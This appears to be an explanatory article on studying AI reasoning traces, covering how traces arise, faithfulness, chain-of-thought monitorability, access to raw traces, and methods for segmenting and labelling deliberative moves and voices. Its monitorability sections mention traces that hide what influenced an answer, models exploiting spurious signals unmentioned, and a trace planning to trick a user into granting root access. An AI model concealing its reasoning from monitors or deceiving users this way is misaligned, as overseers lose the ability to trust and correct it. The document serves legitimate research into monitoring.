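# Detecting deliberation and distinguishing voices in the reasoning traces of AI models

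## What a reasoning trace is and three questions to ask of it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, often at great length, before it gives an answer. This intermediate text is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early reasoning models. Developers usually make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

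Traces tend to read like a person's working notes, with false starts, second thoughts and checks. Some read more like a transcript of several people arguing. This makes it tempting to treat them as evidence of how a model reached its answer, and AI companies already monitor them for misbehaviour. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the reliability of this monitoring is still poorly understood.

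Here is a constructed trace, which no model wrote. It solves a Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. The task is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, an example from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*.

1. I need 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.
2. 30 + 3 - 4 = 29.
3. That misses 32.
4. Wait, 32 is 8 times 4, so can I get 8 from 25, 30 and 3?
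5. 30 - 25 + 3 = 8.
6. So (30 - 25 + 3) x 4 = 32.
7. Check that each number is used once. Yes.
8. But must every intermediate value be whole? 5, 8 and 32 are, so it holds.

Each numbered line is a step, the unit into which an analyst cuts a trace.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next one. The surrounding software picks one of them, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

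S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(0) is the user's prompt, M is one run of the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing in the loop changes when the trace stops and the answer starts. The model writes the answer with the prompt and the whole trace as its input, and that is all it means for a trace to condition an answer: step 6 is sitting in the input, and a different step 6 could make a different answer more likely. (A few models don't write strictly token by token. DiffusionGemma, the subject of *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), works on a whole canvas of text at a time and goes in order only from one canvas to the next.)

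Levy and colleagues offer an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results, since nothing else survives the reset. You would not write down everything you did in your head to get them, and you might use abbreviations that mean something only to you. The model is in the same position, with one run in place of the ten seconds. (Real systems cache some internal results to save time, but the cache holds nothing that a fresh run over the same tokens wouldn't recreate.)

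So the board holds what the next run needs, which may be much less than a record of what the last run did. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each entry comes from sums of products of the earlier ones. A program that computes 42 needs the five numbers before it, but those numbers don't explain how it got 42. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its list would start 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would work just as well. Similarly, a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" might do some job in the model's computation other than reconsidering.

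That last step is an argument about what is possible. Some experiments give it some support. Levy and colleagues cite work, including *Beyond Semantics*, in which models trained on irrelevant intermediate text still answered accurately. But they allow that a model first trained on a great deal of human writing may tend to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, because a private code would conflict with what it learned from that writing. How far real traces depart from their plain reading is an empirical question.

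### What the training rewards

In the usual set-up, the reward depends only on the answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) formally defines a reward that depends on a rollout (one completion sampled from the model) only through its final token. For the puzzle above, a grading program would check that the final expression equals 32 and uses the right numbers. It would give the same reward whether the model had written all eight steps, the first six, or a page of unrelated text.

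The text still matters if the model can't get the answer without it. The same paper studies a task in which the model receives a starting point and a jumble of links that form two separate chains, and must find the end of the chain containing that point. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can't do this in a single step. But with suitable training examples, rewarding only the last token can lead it to follow the chain link by link. A reward based only on the answer can thus produce real stepwise working, but only as a side effect, and only where the steps help the model earn the reward.

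Writing out its reasoning often doesn't help a model answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much the answer depended on the trace. They cut the trace off at each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's eventual answer with its probability after the full trace. The score is the average difference, so a score near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote anything. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1, though the score rose on Countdown. Where the trace ended up both unimportant and too vague for an outside checker, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy, so those puzzles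 probably never needed written working. I would not assume the figure of 19 in 40 holds for a large model on a hard problem.

 

Grading the text as well may not solve this problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how a reward model, which scores outputs during training, can favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one because it has no access to the computation behind either. Leaving the text ungraded avoids this pressure but does not make traces faithful. The same paper reports that when answer-only training makes a model exploit a spurious signal more often, the model does not mention the signal more often.

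Rewarding faithfulness directly has had mixed results. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), correctness stagnated under a combined reward for faithfulness and correctness. Yu and colleagues, however, matched the usual accuracy with a combined reward and made answers depend more on the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports substantially restoring informative traces in models that earlier training had degraded. Developers can evidently shape the text deliberately, but someone who has only the trace usually doesn't know whether they did.

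### Moves, voices, faithfulness and monitorability

A *deliberative move* is a step that examines, questions, revises or weighs earlier reasoning instead of extending it. Step 7 is one because it reviews the solution, whereas step 5 only continues the calculation.

A *voice* is a set of passages in one trace that a reader or a judge model (a language model with instructions to label text) attributes to one viewpoint. For example, a reader might attribute steps 1 to 6 to a solver and steps 7 and 8 to a checker. *The ConDialInt Model* explains that French linguists distinguish *dialogal* discourse, which has two speakers, from *dialogic* discourse, in which two points of view meet and a single speaker may express both. Voices in a trace are dialogic because one model wrote every token.

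*Faithfulness* is how accurately a trace represents what produced the answer. If a model had memorised the solution to this puzzle and wrote out a search for it anyway, the trace would be unfaithful, even though all its arithmetic is correct.

*Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader of the trace can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour. For example, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a monitor can flag deception when the trace sets out a plan to trick the user into granting root access. Bürger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of property: why the model gave its answer, what steps or topics it went through, and what the output is like, such as whether a piece of code cheats. A trace may be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another. Monitoring requires more than a match between the text and the model's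 computation, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats as one of five conditions, any of which can fail.

### Thought as conversation

The idea that reasoning is a kind of talk is far older than language models. Plato believed that thinking was the soul speaking to itself. *Care of the S* connects this view with the early twentieth-century American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who described thinking in *Mind Self and Society* as an "internalized conversation of gestures". For example, a person who expects an argument with a friend can take the friend's side in advance and reply to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, these internal responses form a running commentary of criticism, approval and suggestions. The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin held that every utterance responds to others and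 anticipates their responses, so even solitary thought has the form of a dialogue.

Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind is a society of many small processes, which he called agents. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes a 1976 draft by Minsky and Seymour Papert that takes talking to oneself literally, holding that the discussions happen and the participants exist. But Minsky's agents are poorly suited to discussion. Singh likens them to simple subroutines, mostly unable to understand one another's languages, and warns against picturing them as a human community. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber try to explain why human reasoning so often leads to bad decisions. They argue that its function is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade.

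These theories are a reason to look for voices in a trace, but they are about people and are not evidence about language models. A model could have learned to write "Wait" and "But" from the human writing in its training data.

Psychologists don't rely only on people's reports of their inner dialogue. The review *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes experiments that interfere with inner speech by having subjects repeat something like the days of the week while doing another task, then measure what gets worse. Reading a model's reasoning trace isn't enough either. We also need to interfere with the trace and measure what gets worse.

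### Three questions

Step 7 reads, "Check that each number is used once. Yes." If we ask *What does the text contain?*, the answer is a check. Careful reading is enough to establish this, and a second reader can confirm it.

*Did the step affect the answer?* Here reading is no help, and somebody has to intervene. They could cut the trace after step 6, have the model answer many times from that point, and compare those answers with the ones it gives after step 7. If (30 - 25 + 3) x 4 comes back every time in both conditions, the check changed nothing. (A check that passes will often look idle on this test. The same habit might rescue the answer in another trace, where step 6 had used 30 twice.)

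*Does the text name what influenced the answer?* Suppose the prompt had ended with the remark "my friend says you multiply by 4 at the end", and the model wrote exactly the same eight steps. Suppose also that it rarely found the solution without the remark. Then the remark helped to produce step 4, on which every later step depends, but it appears nowhere in the trace. Step 7 is still a check despite this omission. An experimenter can discover the remark's influence only by varying the prompt, as in hint tests, which plant a cue and look for a mention of it.

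A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something else that influenced it. Bürger and colleagues showed this with a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They looked at cases where the trace was necessary, meaning the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a given fact about the patient. If it were right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact would have influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

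A trace can be necessary for reaching a diagnosis and still omit a factor that influenced it. Bürger and colleagues give the example of laboratory values in unfamiliar units. The model may need to write out the conversion, but the patient's age can then change the diagnosis within a single run without being mentioned in the trace. Their method measures rates over many samples, so it can't show whether sex affected any one diagnosis. They also expect traces to become monitorable when an influence takes many consecutive runs to work through. That would fit an earlier study by Emmons and colleagues, in which the trace was necessary and monitors caught nearly everything.

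## Collecting traces and cutting them into steps

Researchers need the text the model actually wrote to count the checks in a trace, or to stop it after step 6 and see what happens next. People outside the company can't get that text for most of the leading commercial models.

### Raw traces and summaries

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the field is empty unless they request one. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies summaries on request. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

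DeepSeek's V4 models return their chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, run it and keep everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models, which its hosted models don't provide.

Access to raw traces can change from one model version to the next. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and Claude 4 switched to summaries. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), however, lists Claude 3.7 among the models that hide their raw traces.

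A summary can leave out important parts of a trace even when everything in it is true. Suppose a summariser condensed the constructed trace to "I noticed that 32 is 8 times 4, made 8 from 30 - 25 + 3, and confirmed that each number is used once." This would omit the failed first attempt, the solver's remark that it missed 32, and the worry about whole numbers. It would also reduce three checks to one, and readers couldn't tell that the solver changed approach. A summary can also hide repetition. If a model writes the same doubt forty times because it is stuck, a competent summary might mention the doubt once.

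Summaries can also be uneven. Anthropic says that in Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of the output are more detailed than the rest. An analyst who plotted deliberative moves by position would find fewer of them after the opening, regardless of how they were distributed in the raw trace.

Belkhiter and colleagues left closed models out of their study because summarised traces can bias comparisons of efficiency. Researchers could estimate what summarising loses by summarising an open model's raw traces, labelling both versions and comparing the counts, but the estimate would hold only for that summariser.

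The model also didn't write its answer from the summary, so researchers can't cut a summary at a chosen point and have the model continue from there. Anthropic and OpenAI return encrypted reasoning that users can send back in later requests but can't read or edit. Researchers can still measure the length of the hidden trace, because OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

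### What to record

The results also depend on settings that are easy to lose track of. An analyst should save the exact model version, the date, the full prompt (including any system instructions and tools), the temperature, the token limit and the number of samples per problem. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one.

The setting a user requests isn't always the one that applies. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a temperature in thinking mode but ignore it without an error message, so a researcher who reports "temperature 0.6" for one of them is reporting a setting that had no effect. On deepseek-v4-flash, a request for "xhigh" effort runs at "high". DeepSeek's Chinese documentation, *thinking mode*, says that deepseek-flash treats any value below 0.95 as 0.95 for top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

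Sometimes the text is missing. Open-weight models often put their reasoning between a pair of tags, but some variants of DeepSeek-R1 leave out the opening tag, according to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*. A script that searches for both tags would find no reasoning in their output. Google's Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考*, warns developers to expect thought blocks with an empty or absent summary. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes missing summaries as expected for some requests, particularly those that include tools. All of these cases belong in the data as missing values, not as traces with zero deliberative moves.

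Truncated traces are harder to handle. A model stops when it reaches its token limit, possibly before it has answered. OpenAI marks such responses "incomplete" and recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A truncated trace is missing its ending, where much of the checking tends to be, so mixing truncated and complete traces can make a model look less careful than it is. But dropping the truncated traces would hide some failures. Fang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Psychic* that on hard coding tasks models often fell into repetitive loops and ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. It's better to keep truncated traces, flag them, and report the results with and without them.

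With only one trace per problem, researchers can't tell a model's habits from accidents of sampling. Belkhiter and colleagues generated five traces per problem on two mathematics benchmarks but only one on several others. They justified this by saying that the five varied little. But they describe the decoding as deterministic. If that means the model always took the most probable token, the five traces would have been nearly identical anyway, so their similarity is weak evidence that one sample is enough.

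### Sentences and paragraphs

Unlike the constructed trace, real traces usually don't have numbered steps. Belkhiter and colleagues surveyed how researchers define a step and found no consensus.

The simplest procedure is to cut at the end of each sentence. This takes almost no computation, and most of the resulting units do only one thing. Errors typically occur in text that isn't ordinary prose, such as decimal points, abbreviations, equations and code, where a program that looks for full stops can cut in the wrong place. The procedure also produces fragments. It would split step 7 in two, for example, and the second part would be just "Yes.", which is meaningless by itself. Belkhiter and colleagues object that a step in mathematical reasoning is usually several sentences long.

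Cutting at the blank lines that models write between thoughts takes just as little computation. Belkhiter and colleagues, who used this method, consider it the most widely adopted. Their steps averaged between 28 and 46 tokens, or a sentence or two, depending on the model and the benchmark. The number of steps varied far more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 14-billion-parameter model averaged 14 steps per trace, while QwQ-32B averaged 40. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 469.

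Labelling the steps takes time even when cutting the trace takes almost none. The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, took about 0.85 seconds per step, which comes to nearly seven minutes for an average AIME trace and about ten hours for 90 of them if the requests run one after another.

Splitting a trace at blank lines makes the steps depend on the model's formatting habits. One model may give every equation its own paragraph, while another may put an attempt, an objection and a correction in a single block. If the constructed trace had no blank lines, this method would return all eight steps as one unit.

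Belkhiter and colleagues wanted to know when models move from building an answer to checking it. They stopped each trace after every step and forced an answer, to find the first step at which the model could answer correctly. In traces that ended correctly, this came about a third of the way through on average. Before that point the models did more restating of the problem and recalling of definitions, which the researchers call constructive steps. After it came more verification and final conclusions, which they call evaluative. They then tracked the ratio

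R = constructive steps so far / (constructive + evaluative steps so far)

and stopped the model once R had stayed at or below a threshold for five steps in a row. A small classifier supplied the labels. On standard benchmarks this saved 20–50% of the tokens at comparable accuracy. On two harder sets of mathematics problems it saved 10–37%, and accuracy fell by between 1.8% and 14%.

This is decent evidence that checking tends to come late, at least in traces that reach the right answer. However, the stopping rule depends on how the trace is cut into steps. Five steps of 34 tokens come to 170 tokens, but with longer paragraphs the same rule would let the model generate many more tokens.

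### Marker words

In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut traces where the wording suggests a change of direction. They use a search pattern to find words and phrases from a fixed list, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and start a new unit at each one. If there are no matches, the whole trace is a single unit.

This also takes almost no work, but it makes some false cuts and misses some real ones. The word "wait" in a problem about train passengers may trigger a false cut. Step 7 of the constructed trace is a plain check with no marker before it, so the method leaves it attached to the preceding calculation. If a model deliberates without using any of the listed words, its whole trace is treated as one step. Using these units to measure deliberation is also somewhat circular. "Wait" often introduces a deliberative move, so cutting there almost guarantees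 that most units will contain one.

Hammoud and colleagues instead cut traces to find good places to resume them. They had a model solve a problem once, split the trace at the markers, and gave the model the first unit, then the first two, and so on, letting it finish from each point. A trace with *n* units therefore produced *n* answers. They compared the accuracy of the most frequent answer with that of the original answer, using seven open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

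The most frequent answer usually did as well or better, with gains of up to 13.33 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 on the 2025 ones. Each year has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to four problems and three. There were also a few losses, the largest being 6.66 points. (That loss implies at least two problems where the original answer was right and the most frequent one wrong, though Hammoud and colleagues report seeing no such case.)

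They also measured how much the answers disagreed, using Shannon entropy:

H = -Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of continuations that gave answer *a*. If every continuation gives the same answer, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. Average entropy was lower on problems that the model had originally answered correctly, so disagreement among the continuations is a warning sign.

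The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Hammoud and colleagues limited each call to 8,192 new tokens. Based on figures from Belkhiter and colleagues, an AIME trace from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the seven models, averages about 13,000 tokens. Many of the original traces probably hit the limit, whereas a continuation from a late cut had another 8,192 tokens to finish. Some of the improvement may come from this extra length. The baseline was also a single answer, so the comparison can't show whether resuming at marker words is more accurate than a vote among the same number of fresh attempts.

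### Merging rules and prompted models

A compromise is to start with sentences and join them up. In the procedure that Fang and colleagues describe, a program merges neighbouring sentences according to their length, transition words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and the boundaries of any code. This avoids many fragments and takes little compute, but somebody has to write and tune the rules, and they sometimes divide the text badly. One of the paper's own examples has a boundary in the middle of a sentence, between "f1(text)" and "does:", apparently because the first part is code. Another segment gets the single label "mental execution", although it works out what one function returns, runs a second function on the result, and then points out a typing error in the first.

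The alternative is to have a language model do the cutting. Belkhiter and colleagues describe two versions. The reasoning model can print a separator whenever it begins a new step, which uses extra tokens and may introduce mistakes, since nobody trained it to do this. Or a second model can divide the finished trace, which leaves the original reasoning alone but makes the units depend on that model's judgement. (A related method cuts where the reasoning model is uncertain about its next token. It needs access to the model's internals and often separates equations that belong together.)

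A model that splits a long trace by copying it out in pieces may drop or reword some of the text. A simple way to check for this is to join the pieces and compare the result with the original. It is better to number the sentences in advance and ask the model only for the numbers at which new steps begin.

It isn't clear which segmentation method Fang and colleagues used. They give the merging rules when describing their approach, but in their experimental set-up they say that two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B, did the segmentation. Anyone repeating the work would first have to settle this.

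After cutting each trace into segments, the researchers turned it into a *thought tree*. A language model attached each segment, in order, to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. A trace that follows one idea makes a deep, narrow tree, and one that keeps trying alternatives makes a broad one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the tree, the raw text and the segment labels to predict whether the answer was correct. The tasks were predicting a program's output, filling in missing code and translating between programming languages. They made the tasks harder by chaining two or three programs together.

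Accuracy ranged from 65% to 89%, but these figures are hard to interpret without the base rates. On the easiest output-prediction tasks, the classifier judged 88% of DeepSeek-R1's traces correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 94% of those tasks, so always guessing "correct" would have done better. The result for QwQ-32B on single-program code completion is much more convincing, because the classifier reached 79% accuracy when about half the answers were correct. With two chained programs, its accuracy was 74%, but 87% of QwQ-32B's answers were wrong, so always guessing "incorrect" would have done better.

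The structure of a trace carries some information about whether it succeeded, though less than the headline results would imply. Part of that information is length, since longer traces with more segments failed more often. Length doesn't seem to explain everything, because a classifier using only length did much worse on some of the harder tasks. But the number of segments was among the stronger predictors, and it depends directly on the rules for cutting traces.

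Fang and colleagues also had the models retry failed tasks, with added advice based on these features. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of its 20 failures on the easiest output-prediction tasks, but only 11 of 51 on tasks with two chained programs. The researchers chose traces they already knew were wrong, and a second attempt without the advice might also have fixed some of them.

### How the cut changes the rate

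The constructed trace contains three checks. Step 3 compares a result with the target, step 7 reviews the use of the numbers, and step 8 tests whether the intermediate values are whole. Here is the share of units that contain a check under different cuts, treating each numbered line as one sentence:

| Where the trace is cut | Units | Units with a check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each sentence | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 of 8 | 38% |
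| At "Wait" and "But" | 1–3, 4–7, 8 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| At "Wait" only | 1–3, 4–8 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

With the same trace and the same definition of a check, one analyst could report that verification makes up 38% of the steps and another that every step involves it, because they cut the trace differently. Removing "But" from the list of markers also changes the number of units with a check from three to two.

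The effect is general. Suppose that each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a check, independently of the others. A unit of *k* sentences then contains at least one check with probability

1 - (1 - p)^k.

If *p* is 10%, the rate is 10% for single sentences, 41% for units of five sentences and 65% for units of ten. Real checks tend to cluster, so the rate would rise more slowly, but it would still rise with unit size.

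How traces are cut into steps can make models appear to differ when they don't. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B's paragraphs were about a third longer than those of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Belkhiter and colleagues tested. If both models checked their work equally often per sentence, QwQ-32B would probably still have a higher rate per paragraph. Reporting the number of checks per thousand tokens alongside the share of steps labeled as checks helps, because the length of a trace doesn't depend on how it is cut. The number of checks may still depend on the cut if each step can receive only one label.

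### Choosing a unit

Small units work best for counting moves, because a sentence or short group of sentences is less likely than a longer passage to combine a calculation with an objection to it. The labeller should still see the surrounding text, since "Yes." might be the result of a check or the answer to a question. The same rule for cutting traces should apply to every model in a comparison, and it's worth repeating the count with a second rule. If the ranking of the models changes, the difference between them may come from how the traces were cut.

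Resampling, in which the model continues many times from a chosen point, takes a lot of computation when the units are small. A trace of 469 steps with 100 continuations from each would require 46,900 runs. Using larger units or choosing a few steps in advance reduces the number of runs. The position of the cut also matters more for resampling than for counting. Hammoud and colleagues kept each marker with the unit it opens, so the text they gave the model stopped just before "Wait", and the model could continue without reconsidering. Cutting just after the word would have pushed the model towards reconsidering every time.

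Distinguishing voices requires a cut wherever the viewpoint might change, and marker words don't always appear at these points. In the reading that assigns steps 1 to 6 to a solver and steps 7 and 8 to a checker, cutting at "Wait" and "But" puts step 7 in the same unit as the solver's steps 4 to 6, and labelling the units later cannot separate them. Splitting the trace into sentences first, then joining neighbours that share a voice, avoids this problem.

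## Labelling verification, objection and other deliberative moves

Step 4 of the constructed trace reads, "Wait, 32 is 8 times 4, so can I get 8 from 25, 30 and 3?" It drops the attempt that gave 29, works backwards from the target and sets a smaller goal. Depending on their list of labels, analysts might call this step backtracking, planning or a change of perspective.

### Label sets chosen in advance

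Several studies use four labels from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. The researchers wanted to know why one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, reached about 60% accuracy on Countdown after reinforcement learning while Llama-3.2-3B reached only 30% with the same training. They counted four behaviours in the models' output:

- *Verification* is the systematic checking of intermediate results ("Let's verify this result by...").
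- *Backtracking* is the explicit revision of an approach after an error ("This approach won't work because...").
- *Subgoal setting* breaks a problem into smaller steps ("To solve this, we first need to...").
- *Backward chaining* works back from the desired outcome ("To reach the target of 75, we need...").

Gandhi and colleagues label four behaviours, chosen partly because they are easy to identify. They don't consider the list complete, and it has no label for ordinary calculation or for an objection that the model raises and then ignores. Before training, Qwen already showed much more of all four behaviours than Llama.

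Even a shared label can have two meanings. Kim and colleagues reused the prompt that Gandhi and colleagues wrote for their judge model. Kim and colleagues describe verification in that prompt as explicitly checking the current result against the target. Step 3 of the constructed trace ("That misses 32") fits this definition. Steps 7 and 8 fit only the broader definition above, because they check the rules of the puzzle.

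Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) added four labels in *Apriel-Reasoner* so that every step would have one. The new labels were problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer, and non-productive repetition. They compared a 15-billion-parameter model's reasoning on AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning. Verification rose from 5.3% of steps to 8.1% and backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%, while non-productive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2%.

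One instruction makes these figures hard to interpret. After labelling the steps, the judge had to review each one and relabel it as non-productive if its conclusion had already appeared, even if the step looked like verification. But a check that recalculates a result and gets the same answer always repeats an earlier conclusion. Some successful checks were probably labelled non-productive, so part of the fall in non-productive steps could be a fall in checking.

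*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) labels sentences by eight functions: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self-checking and final answer emission. In 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, active computation made up 32.7% of sentences and uncertainty management 14.0%. Uncertainty management includes confusion, re-evaluation, alternative plans and backtracking, so these labels can't show whether a model objected to a step or abandoned its approach.

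An older set of labels comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied how people solve mathematics problems. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), he based his theory on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud. The theory divides their work into six kinds of episode: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) automates this labelling, sentence by sentence, for a range of models.

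Schoenfeld's labels separate carrying out a plan from trying things to see what happens, while Pardinas and colleagues would mostly label both as forward reasoning. But none of Schoenfeld's six labels is for objections or backtracking, so a change of approach shows up only as a move between episodes, such as from Verify to Explore.

Episode labels can also show what a model cuts when it writes less. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a training method that shortens traces. The researchers used eight episode types, extended from Schoenfeld's list, and found that each type's share of tokens barely changed. The model wrote less of everything, including checks, which total length alone could not have shown.

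### Labels for conversation

Kim and colleagues borrow their labels from conversation. Their judge model counts four behaviours in each trace:

- *Question and answer* means posing a question and later answering it ("Why...? Because...").
- *Perspective shift* means moving to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.
- *Conflict of perspectives* means disagreement, correction or tension with another perspective ("Wait, that can't be right...").
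- *Reconciliation* means combining or resolving conflicting views ("So perhaps both are true if...").

These definitions are broad. For example, Kim and colleagues count "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" as question and answer, though it could describe any trial calculation. A model that corrects its own arithmetic can count as having a conflict of perspectives, even if nothing else in the text suggests a second viewpoint. High counts are therefore weak evidence that a trace contains several voices. The judge also returns only a total for each trace, so readers can't see which sentences it counted.

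They also use Interaction Process Analysis, which the sociologist Robert Bales devised for coding what people say in small groups. It has twelve roles in four groups:

- *Giving:* gives suggestions, opinions or orientation. Orientation means factual information, including repetition and confirmation.
- *Asking:* asks for suggestions, opinions or orientation.
- *Positive:* shows solidarity, releases tension (for instance by joking) or agrees.
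- *Negative:* shows antagonism, shows tension (which includes expressing uncertainty) or disagrees.

Bales's scheme has no role for checking. The "Yes" in step 7 could be labelled as agreement or, if read as a confirmation, as giving orientation. Some roles also presuppose another person. Showing solidarity means raising someone else's status, and showing antagonism can mean lowering it. In a trace, the other person can only be a voice the reader has already inferred.

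| Label set | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Four cognitive behaviours | Checking a result from changing approach | An objection the model ignores from ordinary text |
| Eight sentence functions | Checking from calculating, recalling and planning | Doubting a step from abandoning an approach |
| Schoenfeld's six episodes | Carrying out a plan from exploring | An objection from other analysis or checking |
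| Four conversational behaviours | Disagreeing from resolving a disagreement | A new approach after a failure from any other new idea |
| Bales's twelve roles | Asking from giving, and agreeing from disagreeing | Confirming a result from stating a fact |

### Label sets learned from data

Researchers who choose their labels in advance may overlook behaviour they didn't expect. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, instead have a language model propose the labels by comparing traces. Their method, LOT, works on two reasoning models at a time:

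1. A language model reads one trace from each reasoning model, both on the same question, and describes how they differ.
2. It looks for those features in other traces and records either whether each feature is present or how often it occurs.
3. A simple classifier uses these records to predict which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the language model reads that pair and proposes more features. The process normally ends after 20 rounds in a row without a change to the list.

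The labelling model was Llama-3.3-70B. The reasoning models appeared only under code names such as "Omelet", so the labelling model couldn't use prior information about them.

Chen and colleagues compared 12 open models on mathematics, science and code. LOT distinguished the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) from the largest (32 billion) with 80–93% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Models closer in size were harder to tell apart. Counting how often each feature occurred, rather than only recording whether it was present, increased accuracy by 3–14%.

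In the comparisons between models of different sizes, LOT's labels beat the four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues by 11.7% on average. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the four behaviours did about as well in three of the comparisons. Their fixed list seems to lose more outside mathematics. On science questions, LOT found that smaller models often kept re-evaluating the same information, and that two of the models sometimes "visualised" a molecule by writing out its structural formula, which no list in the table above would pick out. When Chen and colleagues made the smaller Qwen3 models reason more like the largest one, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3–5.7%.

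LOT is designed to tell models apart, so it is poorly suited to building a general list of deliberative moves. If two models check their work equally often and in the same way, LOT may never list checking as a move. Some of its labels also require expert judgement. For example, one feature of smaller models is applying the wrong scientific theory, which a labelling model can recognise only if it can identify the right one.

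Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for categories of sentence in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes each token. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of patterns and rebuilds each input from only a few of them. Researchers often give sparse autoencoders thousands of patterns, but Venhoff and colleagues allowed between 5 and 50, so that each would have to capture a broad type of sentence.

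A language model then read 100 sentences that strongly activated each pattern, along with 100 random sentences from the same group, and wrote a title and description. The researchers scored each list of categories on three things:

- *Consistency:* how accurately a language model could use the descriptions to sort sentences.
- *Completeness:* how confidently it could place sentences in their assigned categories.
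- *Independence:* what share of the category pairs it rated as clearly different.

Across nine reasoning models, 10 to 20 categories captured most of what longer lists did, and the final lists had 5 to 15. The researchers retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, and on average 93.3% of the categories matched between runs, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders. The categories therefore don't depend much on the random starting point, although the researchers still chose how many to allow and assumed that a sentence usually belongs to one to three of them.

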